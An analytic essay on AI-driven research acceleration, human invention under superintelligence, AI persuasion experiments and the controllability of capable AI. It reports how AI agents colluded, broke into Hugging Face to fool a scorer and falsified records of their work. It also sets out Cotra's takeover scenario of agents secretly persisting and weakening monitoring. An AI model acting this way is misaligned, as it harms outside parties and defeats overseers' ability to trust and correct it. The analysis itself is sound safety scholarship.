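| Productivity gains that workers report | 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers, about 4 times at Anthropic | People are bad at judging this |
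| Choosing what to do next in AI research | Claude Mythos Preview beat researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 models | Covers single decisions, not whole projects |

Most of these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the product it is measuring. They also measure different things, so the eightfold increase in code doesn't contradict the fourfold increase in productivity. Self-reported gains deserve particular suspicion. A 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

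The 26 percent figure grew very fast, but it doesn't imply a large acceleration yet. Suppose AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. The research would then go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few percent, so a modest speedup today is weak evidence about what will happen when AI takes over the last human tasks.

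Those tasks may be the hardest ones to automate. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Models also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they did, so somebody has to check their work. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

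Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. In a 2025 study, forecasters estimated the chance that the growth rate of *effective compute*, which combines computing power and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20 percent, and the median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record of predictions, said 8 percent. All of them could be right, because an AI could build its own successor but take as long as people do.

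### The measurement that would settle it

The most important unknown is how much more research gets done when the AI gets better. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that existing tests measure parts of the feedback loop, but not whether making an AI better at research speeds up later AI development.

Cunningham and colleagues would like to see an AI company measure this with a randomized trial. The company could randomly assign its newest model to some research teams and an older one to others, give every team the same computing power and time, and compare how much each team improved training efficiency. If the newer model scored three points higher on Epoch's index, its teams would have to make about 52 percent more progress than the others to reach the threshold of 15 percent per point.

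The trial would show how strong the feedback is, but the company would still need to know r to work out how strong it has to be. A good estimate of r requires figures that companies keep secret, such as how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. No public data exist on the last of these. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures to officials and independent auditors. That seems sensible, since a company might not want to publish a result that would invite regulation.

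A second trial could settle the dispute over computing power. The company would give some teams more researchers, others more computing power, and others more of both. This would be expensive, but the company could save money by using AI researchers instead of people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress in each case, though their guesses may be no better than the engineers' guesses about their own productivity.

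One trial would not show how long an acceleration would last, because ideas could become harder to find or a new bottleneck could appear, so the company would have to repeat the trial with each major model. If the gain per point rose from 9 percent to 12 and then to 14, there would still be some time to prepare before it reached 15.

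## Would anything be left for people to invent?

If the last-invention claim is right, people will no longer need to invent anything once superintelligence exists and has robots and laboratories as well as computers. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, rejected the claim in a March 2026 article in the Taipei Times. He is willing to assume that future systems will experiment and find new solutions, but he objects that invention is limited by its weakest step, that AI would have to outperform people who use AI, and that much of the knowledge inventors need has never been written down.

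### The weakest link

Frey's example of a weak link is the space shuttle Challenger, which had world-class engines and software but broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold. Similarly, a brilliant idea for a drug helps nobody until someone has run the clinical trials, manufactured the drug and persuaded a regulator to approve it.

Suppose a drug takes 4 years to discover and 8 to test. If AI makes discovery instantaneous, the drug takes 8 years instead of 12, so the whole process is only 1.5 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would also have to cut the testing time by 85 percent.

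Each drug would still take eight years, but more drugs could be developed in that time. A superintelligence could discover a hundred at once, and hospitals could test them side by side if enough patients volunteered. It could also choose better candidates. If the share of drugs that fail their trials fell from nine in ten to half, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments.

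In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that trials often require thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and that computation alone can't remove this bottleneck. But testing is slow for several reasons, and a superintelligence could do more about some than others. The table breaks down the imaginary drug's eight years, using made-up numbers.

| Cause of delay | Example | Years | Could a superintelligence shorten it? |
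|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | A slow disease takes years to get worse, even without the drug | 3 | Only by finding an early sign that predicts the outcome |
| Lack of knowledge | Nobody knows the right dose, so the company tries several on small groups first | 2 | Yes, if it understands the body well enough |
| Organization | Hospitals have to find patients, and a factory has to make the doses | 2 | Mostly |
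| Rules | A regulator has to study the results | 1 | Only if people let it |

If a superintelligence eliminated discovery time, lack of knowledge and organizational delays, developing the drug would take four years, a third of the original time. If the regulator also approved it immediately, it would take three years.

The real proportions differ from drug to drug. The United States first authorized a COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The vaccine's makers overlapped the stages of testing and began manufacturing before they knew whether it worked. So a lot of the usual delay isn't biological. But the trial was also quick because the virus was spreading so fast that many volunteers who got the placebo soon caught it. A trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia twenty years later can't produce results that quickly.

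Even the biological delay comes partly from a lack of knowledge, because researchers wait to see what a drug does when they can't predict it. A superintelligence might be able to predict it, but people would have little reason to trust its predictions until it had correctly predicted the results of many ordinary trials. The first drugs might therefore take much longer than later ones.

The weakest-link objection is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to invent slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect people to do the inventing. Frey thinks people will move to whatever bottlenecks remain, because judgment and know-how matter most there. However, some bottlenecks, such as waiting for a tumor to grow, don't require judgment. Others, such as regulatory approval of a drug, require judgment but don't involve inventing anything.

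A better reason to expect that people would still have something to invent would be that some step of invention had to stay human. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of research that consists of summarizing papers and moving fluids between test tubes. If AI can only summarize, people still have to move the fluids before anyone can write the next paper, but a superintelligence with good robots could do both.

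### People who use the machine

AI would be the last invention only if people also became unnecessary as partners and supervisors, so Frey thinks it would have to outperform people who use AI. He argues that combining human and machine judgment works better than relying on either alone, because people and machines have different blind spots. One of his examples is an amateur who beat the best Go programs.

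Different blind spots are not enough, though. Suppose a machine answers 980 of 1,000 engineering questions correctly, an engineer answers 800 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she overrules the machine whenever they disagree, she will correct 16 of its 20 wrong answers but replace 196 of its right answers with wrong ones. She helps only if she can tell which of their disagreements she is right about.

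Chess is the best-known test of such teams. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won a "freestyle" tournament, where players could use any help they liked, against a field that included grandmasters with computers. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen recalls that the human usually decided which program to trust when two disagreed, rather than contributing chess judgment. He writes that engines have been too strong for this to make sense "for years". Programs with different designs still disagree, but another program now chooses between them.

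So people probably stopped adding strength between the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and the early 2020s. The evidence is too poor to give a more exact date. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by Kenneth Regan, compares teams with engines by checking their moves with Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013. This puts games from different tournaments on one scale, but an engine may count a good move as a mistake because it misjudges the position. The teams and the engines also had different amounts of time to think. Results are not much better evidence, because very strong players draw most of their games, which could hide a small human contribution. A fairer test would give a team and an engine the same computers and time, and have them play thousands of games from unbalanced positions.

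Communication is another problem for such teams. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) point out that people on a team can discuss what each is good at, whereas a neural network may be unable to explain itself. A superintelligence could presumably explain itself very well, but the engineer might not understand the explanation.

The chess precedent suggests that a partnership between people and machines can work for a few years and then stop being useful, and that the partner with different blind spots could be another machine. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so programs can practice millions of times and their skill can be measured precisely. An inventor has to decide what is worth inventing, and often can't tell for years whether an idea was good. People may therefore remain useful partners for longer in invention than they did in chess, though that wouldn't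 make them useful forever.

### Knowledge nobody wrote down

In the early twentieth century, delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union traveled to see how Henry Ford's factories worked. Frey argues that they couldn't have learned this from blueprints, because the knowledge was in the workers' routines and how they solved daily problems. Other companies found Toyota's production system hard to copy for the same reason. The Gradient quotes the writer Dan Wang's example of a beginner in a well-equipped kitchen, who probably won't cook a great dish even with an extraordinarily detailed recipe.

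This objection is strong against a chatbot that has only read recipes, but much weaker against a superintelligence that can practise cooking. Cooks learn from their mistakes, and robots could do the same. If one robot learned to make a good sauce, every other robot could copy the skill, whereas each new human cook has to learn it from scratch.

Frey considers putting cameras and microphones everywhere to record what workers know, but objects that workers might not cooperate and that recording everything would break European privacy law. Both points are reasonable, but a superintelligence wouldn't have to copy human workers. It could run its own factory, learn from its own mistakes and record only its robots. That might take years, because machines can't speed up physical processes the way they can speed up games of chess.

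Some unwritten knowledge is about particular people, such as what they like and what they would never put up with. An AI could not learn this by practicing in an empty factory. The Gradient adds that even if AI could produce everything, people would still have to decide together what it should produce. But that would make people necessary as clients, not as inventors. An architect's clients may ask for a kitchen that faces the garden, but the architect still designs the house.

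### Who discovered the enzyme system?

A dispute about a biological discovery shows which steps still needed people in 2026. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting examples of *reverse transcriptase*, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

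Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme, and picked out 20 for a closer look. This would have taken an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed repeating DNA beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement looks like CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

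According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. The company claimed only that Claude seemed to be the first to recognize the repeats and other features of the larger system. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says Claude wasn't the first to make the finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said it matched research his team had been sharing with Claude. He told elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that his team had identified the same sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had not published the results. Claude had access to his thesis draft,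 his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

Mestre says he has no proof that Claude used any of this. In a CNN report that Scripps News republished as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says the search more plausibly relied on more human knowledge and direction than Anthropic suggested. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic denies training the model on users' transcripts.

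Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues give some evidence for Anthropic's version in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Their records show that the agent found the pattern by looking directly at the DNA, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This is decent evidence that Claude could have spotted the repeats without help, but it doesn't rule out that something in its training made it more likely to find them interesting. The researchers also work for Anthropic, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

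| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing which enzyme to look for | Anthropic's scientists |
| Searching the database | Claude |
| Noticing the repeats | Claude, and Mestre's group earlier, by his account |
| Running the laboratory experiments | Anthropic's scientists |
| Finding out what the system does | Nobody so far |

If Mestre's account is right, his group deserves credit for noticing the repeats first. Claude's search could still be impressive, just as it is impressive when a student proves Pythagoras's theorem without having seen a proof. But that is true only if Claude had no help, which is the disputed point.

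The case supports Frey's view of AI in 2026, because people chose the question and did the experiments. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that letting the model judge what was interesting was "a real shift", but that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London doesn't think robots are close to doing the fiddly one-off experiments that a good student does almost instinctively. A superintelligence with robots as skillful as that student could do all of this work too.

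### Restrepo's model

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to human work if machines could do all of it. He assumes that computing power will keep growing without limit, and that enough of it can replace any kind of human work, including physical work. For each kind of work, he writes:

X = L + Q/α

- X is the total amount of the work.
- L is the amount that people do.
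- Q is the computing power that the economy uses for it.
- α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work.

Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes every α finite. Some values of α could still be enormous, so replacing people may not be worthwhile even when it is possible.

He then distinguishes two kinds of work. The economy can't keep growing without more *bottleneck work*, unless the price of that work rises without limit. He suggests this may include producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. *Supplementary work* is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. His suggested examples are crafts, hospitality and perhaps his own profession, academic economics.

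The model's main result follows in four steps:

1. Computing power grows, but the supply of human work doesn't.
2. If people did all of one kind of bottleneck work, it would hold back the rest of the economy, and its price would keep rising.
3. Eventually it would be cheaper to use computing power, so computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people.
4. Supplementary work holds nothing back, so its price may never rise enough to make replacing people worthwhile.

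Wages then depend on the cost of computing power. Suppose one unit of computing power produces $3 of output, and replacing an hour of a surveyor's work takes 10 units. Her work saves $30 of computing power an hour, so she can earn that much but no more. Replacing a potter for an hour might take 50 units, or $150. But if there are plenty of potters, he may earn only $20, and nobody would spend $150 to replace him.

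These wages stop growing even though the economy keeps growing. Suppose all human work is worth 100 million units of computing power. If computers supply another 100 million units, wages make up half of all income. If they supply 9.9 billion, wages make up 1 percent. Workers are no poorer, but nearly all the new income goes to whoever owns the computers.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. He admits that this argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the machines for them. Even if total wages rise, a worker whose skill suddenly becomes cheap to replace could lose a lot.

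The model treats all scientific work as a bottleneck, so computers end up doing every kind. People can still do science, but their work is added to the machines' work rather than multiplied by it. If the two were multiplied, losing half the human scientists would halve research. Because they are added, if computers did the work of a million scientists and a thousand people worked alongside them, losing half the people would reduce research by only 0.05 percent.

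Output growth would depend on how fast computing power grew. If computing power grew by a constant 20 percent a year and ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in his model), output would grow by 20 × (1 + 1/2), or 30 percent a year. That is extremely fast, but output would explode only if computing power did too.

Restrepo assumes that machines can do the things Frey doubts they can do, so he doesn't refute Frey. His argument about the "human touch" is also more convincing for some kinds of work than others. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better machine doctor for their sick child because it lacked that touch, and most parents probably wouldn't. But few people would want a better speaker to replace the bride's sister at a wedding. No amount of computing power can turn a machine into her sister, so α may be infinite for work that people value because of who does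 it.

### Inventing when nobody needs it

Even in Restrepo's model, somebody could still earn a living as an inventor. Suppose a superintelligence could design a better board game than any human, but the computing power this takes would be worth $50,000 in fusion research. If a human designer charges $20,000, a publisher may prefer to hire her, even though the machine could do the job without her.

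Rules could also protect human inventors. The Gradient mentions that drivers on the London Underground earn nearly twice the national median, although the technology to replace them at least partly has existed for decades. A country could decide that only people may design its school curriculum or write its laws. If machines did this work much better, the country would end up with a much worse curriculum or much worse laws than it could have had, and reserving cancer research for people would be cruel.

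Others would invent for pleasure. A cook could be the first person or machine to make a certain dish, because there are so many possible recipes. Being first would be harder in a field where everyone wants the answer. A mathematician might have to ask the machine not to tell her whether it had already proved her theorem, and a proof she found might be new only to her.

Mestre's complaint gives some idea of how that could feel. He says his group had known about the system since 2022, and then a company announced that its AI had discovered it in a 21-hour search. If superintelligence existed, this could happen to anyone working on an important problem.

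### What unneeded invention is worth

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. Losing their jobs would be the smaller difficulty, because they could fill their time with leisure, but much leisure would lose its point too. For example, someone who runs to stay healthy would have no reason to run if a pill worked better. One of Bostrom's answers is that people can give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they decide to get the ball into the hole using only clubs.

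Invention could become a game of the same kind. An engineer might try to build a radio from parts she made herself, although she could have a better one delivered in an hour. She would gain skill and satisfaction from building it, even though the radio would be worth little.

Restrepo thinks work gave people the sense that they would be missed, and games can't easily replace that. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI world "we would not be missed". The engineer with the radio can choose a difficult goal, but she can't make other people depend on her reaching it.

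This is a serious loss, even though individual inventors have always been fairly easy to replace. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, so the world would have had telephones without Bell. But people still needed inventors, and Bell could be proud of being one. That pride would be harder to justify if machines could do everything inventors did.

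People can also be missed by those who know them. A father who makes up a bedtime story isn't competing with a superintelligence, even if it could tell a better one, because his daughter wants his story. But a patient wants the drug that works best, and it would be wrong to give her a worse one so that a human chemist could feel useful.

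## Could people still control an AI more capable than themselves?

People can safely leave inventing to machines only if they can still correct the machines. This is where the claim that superintelligence raises ethical problems of a new kind is most convincing, because earlier technologies didn't resist correction. The argument has three steps:

1. An AI that plans much better than people can gain power over them.
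2. With enough power, it can stop people from correcting it.
3. So its goals have to be right from the start.

A machine might resist human control even if it weren't hostile and didn't enjoy power. Power helps with almost any goal, and a machine is less likely to achieve its current goal if people change that goal. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is true, intelligence alone wouldn't give the machine a good goal.

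### Whether ability gives power

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the first step. They define *capability* as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and *power* as the ability to change the environment. Capability belongs to the AI system, but its power depends on what people connect it to and let it do. They think Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, confuses the two in his definition of "powerful AI". His definition starts with abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and then adds actions, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. A system can take those actions only if somebody gives it a budget and a laboratory.

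Prison guards can control people cleverer than themselves because a locked cell limits what even a very capable person can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep similar limits on AI because they think using it without oversight is bad for business, and they want regulation where that incentive isn't enough. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that an AI can't remove external limits by improving its own design. To them, controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard or require scientific breakthroughs. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, calls that view "deeply wrong".

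The chemist could still talk to a guard, bribe him or build a tool, and an AI could turn ability into power in similar ways. It could persuade people to give it more freedom, or earn money. If an owner gives a trading program $1 million and it makes 30 percent a year, the program will manage nearly $14 million after ten years, although nobody decided to make it powerful. An AI could also design technology that others depend on, such as the software for a power grid.

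Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people grant the power in these cases. But people grant it gradually and for good reasons, mainly that the system is capable. The distinction between capability and power is therefore correct but gives less protection than it seems to. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on their book's website, that greater intelligence may not always lead directly to greater power, but they see no reason why the limits should be close to human ability.

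### An experiment on persuasion

Persuasion is the easiest of these routes to test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there was no particular reason why evolution would have brought humans close to the limit of such skills. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from training and tools as well as biology, so people will also get better as AI improves.

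*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on persuasion by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

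| Persuader | Number | Advantages | Extra change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | A small bonus for the best | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 earlier conversations each | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Selected from 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the topics and did 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
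| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Spent 8 more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and every group except the ordinary people competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect above the AI average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to people.

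The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because limiting the speed and length of the AI's output removed its advantage, which eight hours of coaching had failed to do. But the slowed AI still tied with some of the best debaters in the world. Few people debate that well, and a campaign could run thousands of copies of the AI at once.

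In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

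The participants were also paid volunteers who talked with strangers by text and had not been told whether a person or an AI was replying. Canvassers might do better face to face, and a friend might do better still. The website stopped everyone from pasting in prepared answers, which probably hurt the humans more than the AI.

Giving 21 pence to charity is barely against anyone's interests, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could still be right, although it looks less likely than before. Persuading a guard to release a dangerous machine would be much harder than changing his opinion of a policy for a few months. But the machine would need to persuade only one guard, and might be able to talk to him every day. The experiments don't show whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect.

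### When a weaker judge can check a stronger worker

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. To control an AI, people have to notice when it does something wrong, even if it is much better at the work than they are. They can do this if checking the work is much easier than doing it and doesn't require trusting the AI.

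A formal proof meets both conditions. Suppose an AI claims that adding two odd numbers always gives an even number, and offers this proof:

1. The first number is 2m + 1, where m is a whole number, because it is odd.
2. The second is 2n + 1, where n is a whole number, for the same reason.
3. Their sum is 2m + 1 + 2n + 1.
4. This equals 2(m + n + 1).
5. So the sum is even, because it is twice a whole number.

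A simple program can check that each line follows from the earlier ones by a rule it already has. If the AI had written 2(m + n) + 1 in line 4, the program would have rejected it. The check doesn't depend on why anybody would try these steps, and it works the same way for a million lines. Computers checked a proof of the Kepler conjecture this way, after human referees had been unable to fully verify an earlier version.

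People still have to check that the proof is about the right statement. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so a mathematician can check the statement even if she could never have found the proof.

The long-term effects of a policy are much harder to check. Suppose an AI recommends a new way of teaching five-year-olds and predicts it will raise their earnings at age 35 by 10 percent. The government tries it in 100 randomly chosen schools. After three years, the children read better than others their age, so the government introduces the method everywhere. The first children will not turn 35 until 30 years after the trial began, and 27 more year groups will have started school by then.

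The reading scores are useful evidence, but a method could improve reading at age eight and still make people worse off at 35, for example by making them less willing to question what they read. The government could also check how accurate the AI's earlier predictions were. That would reveal an incompetent adviser but not necessarily a dishonest one, which would have good reason to be accurate about anything the government can check.

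Most work falls between these two cases. An engineer can test a bridge design by calculating the loads, but she may have to wait decades to see how a new material ages. People can reduce the danger by choosing plans they can reverse or asking for plans whose parts they can check separately.

An explanation from the AI may not help much. In the persuasion experiments, whether participants felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The participants weren't experts and had only a few minutes, so a government department should do better, but it would also face a more capable adviser.

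To control an AI, people must be able to correct its mistakes as well as notice them. A very capable AI might resist correction, for example by hiding copies of itself, but even if it didn't resist, people could be unable to correct it because they depend on it. Suppose an AI has run a country's power grid for 20 years and the engineers who could run the grid by hand have retired. If the AI starts to favor some regions unfairly, the government may put up with this, because switching the AI off would leave everybody without electricity.

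### How right the first goals have to be

Developers have to get an AI's goals right from the start only if people lose the ability to correct it before they find out what is wrong with it. If control weakens gradually, developers can learn from less capable systems, although Bostrom doubted they would get more than one attempt with a superintelligence.

Even a machine with a badly flawed goal would be fairly safe if it always let people change the goal or switch the machine off. This is close to Good's condition that the machine be docile. Designing a machine that accepts correction seems easier than writing down everything people value.

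Checking whether a machine really accepts correction could still be difficult, because one that only pretends to may behave exactly the same as long as people can switch it off. People would have to judge its willingness from evidence, as they judge the effects of a school policy, rather than prove it, and the most important evidence might come too late.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of them and intended each to work alone.

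OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) gives a higher number on the message board, "thousands".

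The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to find out how to cheat. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the way the instructions required. They had found another way to get the answers, but expected an automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of the agents that joined the attack were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI didn't use a scorer that checked for cheating, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

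The evidence about motive is the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain why they acted. It shows that agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and that they often joined to help other agents. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents on the board during the main part of the attack took part. At least one refused and called the activity malicious in its reasoning, which a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

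The investigators also found that agents had falsified records of what they had done in about 7 percent of the transcripts. These cases all occurred in small and obvious tests, though the investigators might have missed subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring had first revealed the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

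The investigators had trouble checking work that was too long to read. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. The model wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that took them some time to notice. The same model had accounted for about 5 percent of the attackers, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They still thought they couldn't have done this kind of investigation in the time they had without AI.

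### Superior ability or poor security?

The incident looks partly like an ordinary security failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In early July, agents overloaded an internal OpenAI system. OpenAI paused some tests and replaced the system, which also erased messages agents had left for each other. It approved new tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

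OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards in the company's products would have detected the attack. If that is true, the agents got as far as they did because OpenAI was less careful with its experiments than with its products. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, published before the August investigations, also blames management rather than extraordinary AI. Recorded Future sells security services, so it benefits if people believe that good security can solve the problem.

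Weak security can't fully explain the attack, because an attacker must also be able and willing to exploit it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI publicly described its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to find and exploit weaknesses in several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient.

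The agents' most important ability was probably working together in large numbers. The investigators think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, but they didn't compare it with a human team. If 700 agents worked for 12 hours, they put in 8,400 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. A large team of skilled hackers might have done the same, although few employers could hire 700 of them for such a short job. As with persuasion, the AI may have worked faster and done more without having better ideas than the best humans.

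Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives a more alarming interpretation. Her personal view is that the incident feels like more than halfway from the cheating AI systems were doing six months earlier to an AI takeover. In her scenario, agents secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, bring in newer and more capable models, and weaken the company's monitoring. The company gives these models more and more of its work, until they control its operations and the development of later AI. Governments and armies may by then depend on the company's systems, which would allow the agents to seize power.

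Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first stage, secretly keeping themselves running, within six months of the report, or by about the end of February 2027. People can test that prediction, but "more than half the way" is much harder to evaluate because nobody has a scale for measuring distance to a takeover. If the scenario has five stages and each has a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 59 percent. The later stages may be more likely than the early ones, because agents that already control the monitoring would be harder to stop.

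How this ended is mildly reassuring. Hugging Face noticed the attack and locked the agents out, so people could still correct them. But the agents had not tried very hard to hide from people, and Cotra thinks they easily could have.

### What would separate the two explanations

An AI company could compare the two explanations by repeating the tests on computers with nothing valuable to attack. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

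| Test | If poor security was the main cause | If superior ability was the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts try to break out of the same setup, with the same access and working hours | They succeed | They fail |
| The same models run in a setup that outside experts consider secure | They stay inside | They still get out |
| Weaker models run in the original setup | Many of them get out | Only the strongest get out |

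If strong models got out of the original setup but not a secure one, better security would be enough for now, but the company would have to repeat the test with every new model. The researchers Axios cites don't expect better security alone to be enough as agents become more capable. The company should also vary the number of agents in the test. If ten stayed inside but a thousand got out, the danger would come from the number of agents, and limiting how many could run together would help.

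None of these tests would explain why the agents tried to break in. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to work together in some situations, which might have made them more likely to join the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models and search the training data for similar behavior. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. If removing the teamwork training stopped agents from joining attacks, the cause would be a choice that OpenAI could reverse; otherwise, the problem would be harder to fix.

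Wijk and colleagues couldn't do any of this, because they had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the attackers. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The company had also excluded its safeguards and the origins of the behavior from the investigation. One reader in the LessWrong discussion suggests the law should require AI companies to accept independent investigations after serious incidents, with the kind of access American investigators get after a plane crash. That seems reasonable, since a company has an interest in which questions investigators ask about its own accident.

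## Should people defer to an AI that reasons better about ethics?

If people and a superintelligence disagreed about what was right, the people might be wrong. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". He meant that if a moral question has a correct answer that reasoning and evidence can reach, a superintelligence would find it more reliably than people do.

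### What there is to be right about

Whether it is wrong to farm fish depends partly on facts, such as how much pain the fish feel and what people would eat instead. A superintelligence could establish these facts better than people can, which would resolve some disagreements. But two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much a fish's pain matters compared with a cheap dinner. Whether a superintelligence could help them depends on what morality is.

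| View of morality | What a correct answer would be | What a superintelligence could do better |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truths exist, whatever people think | A fact that everyone might have wrong | Find the fact, if reasoning can reach it |
| Morality depends on human attitudes | Whatever follows from what people care about | Work out what follows, and predict what people would think with better information |
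| There are no moral facts | There isn't one | Correct mistakes about facts and logic |

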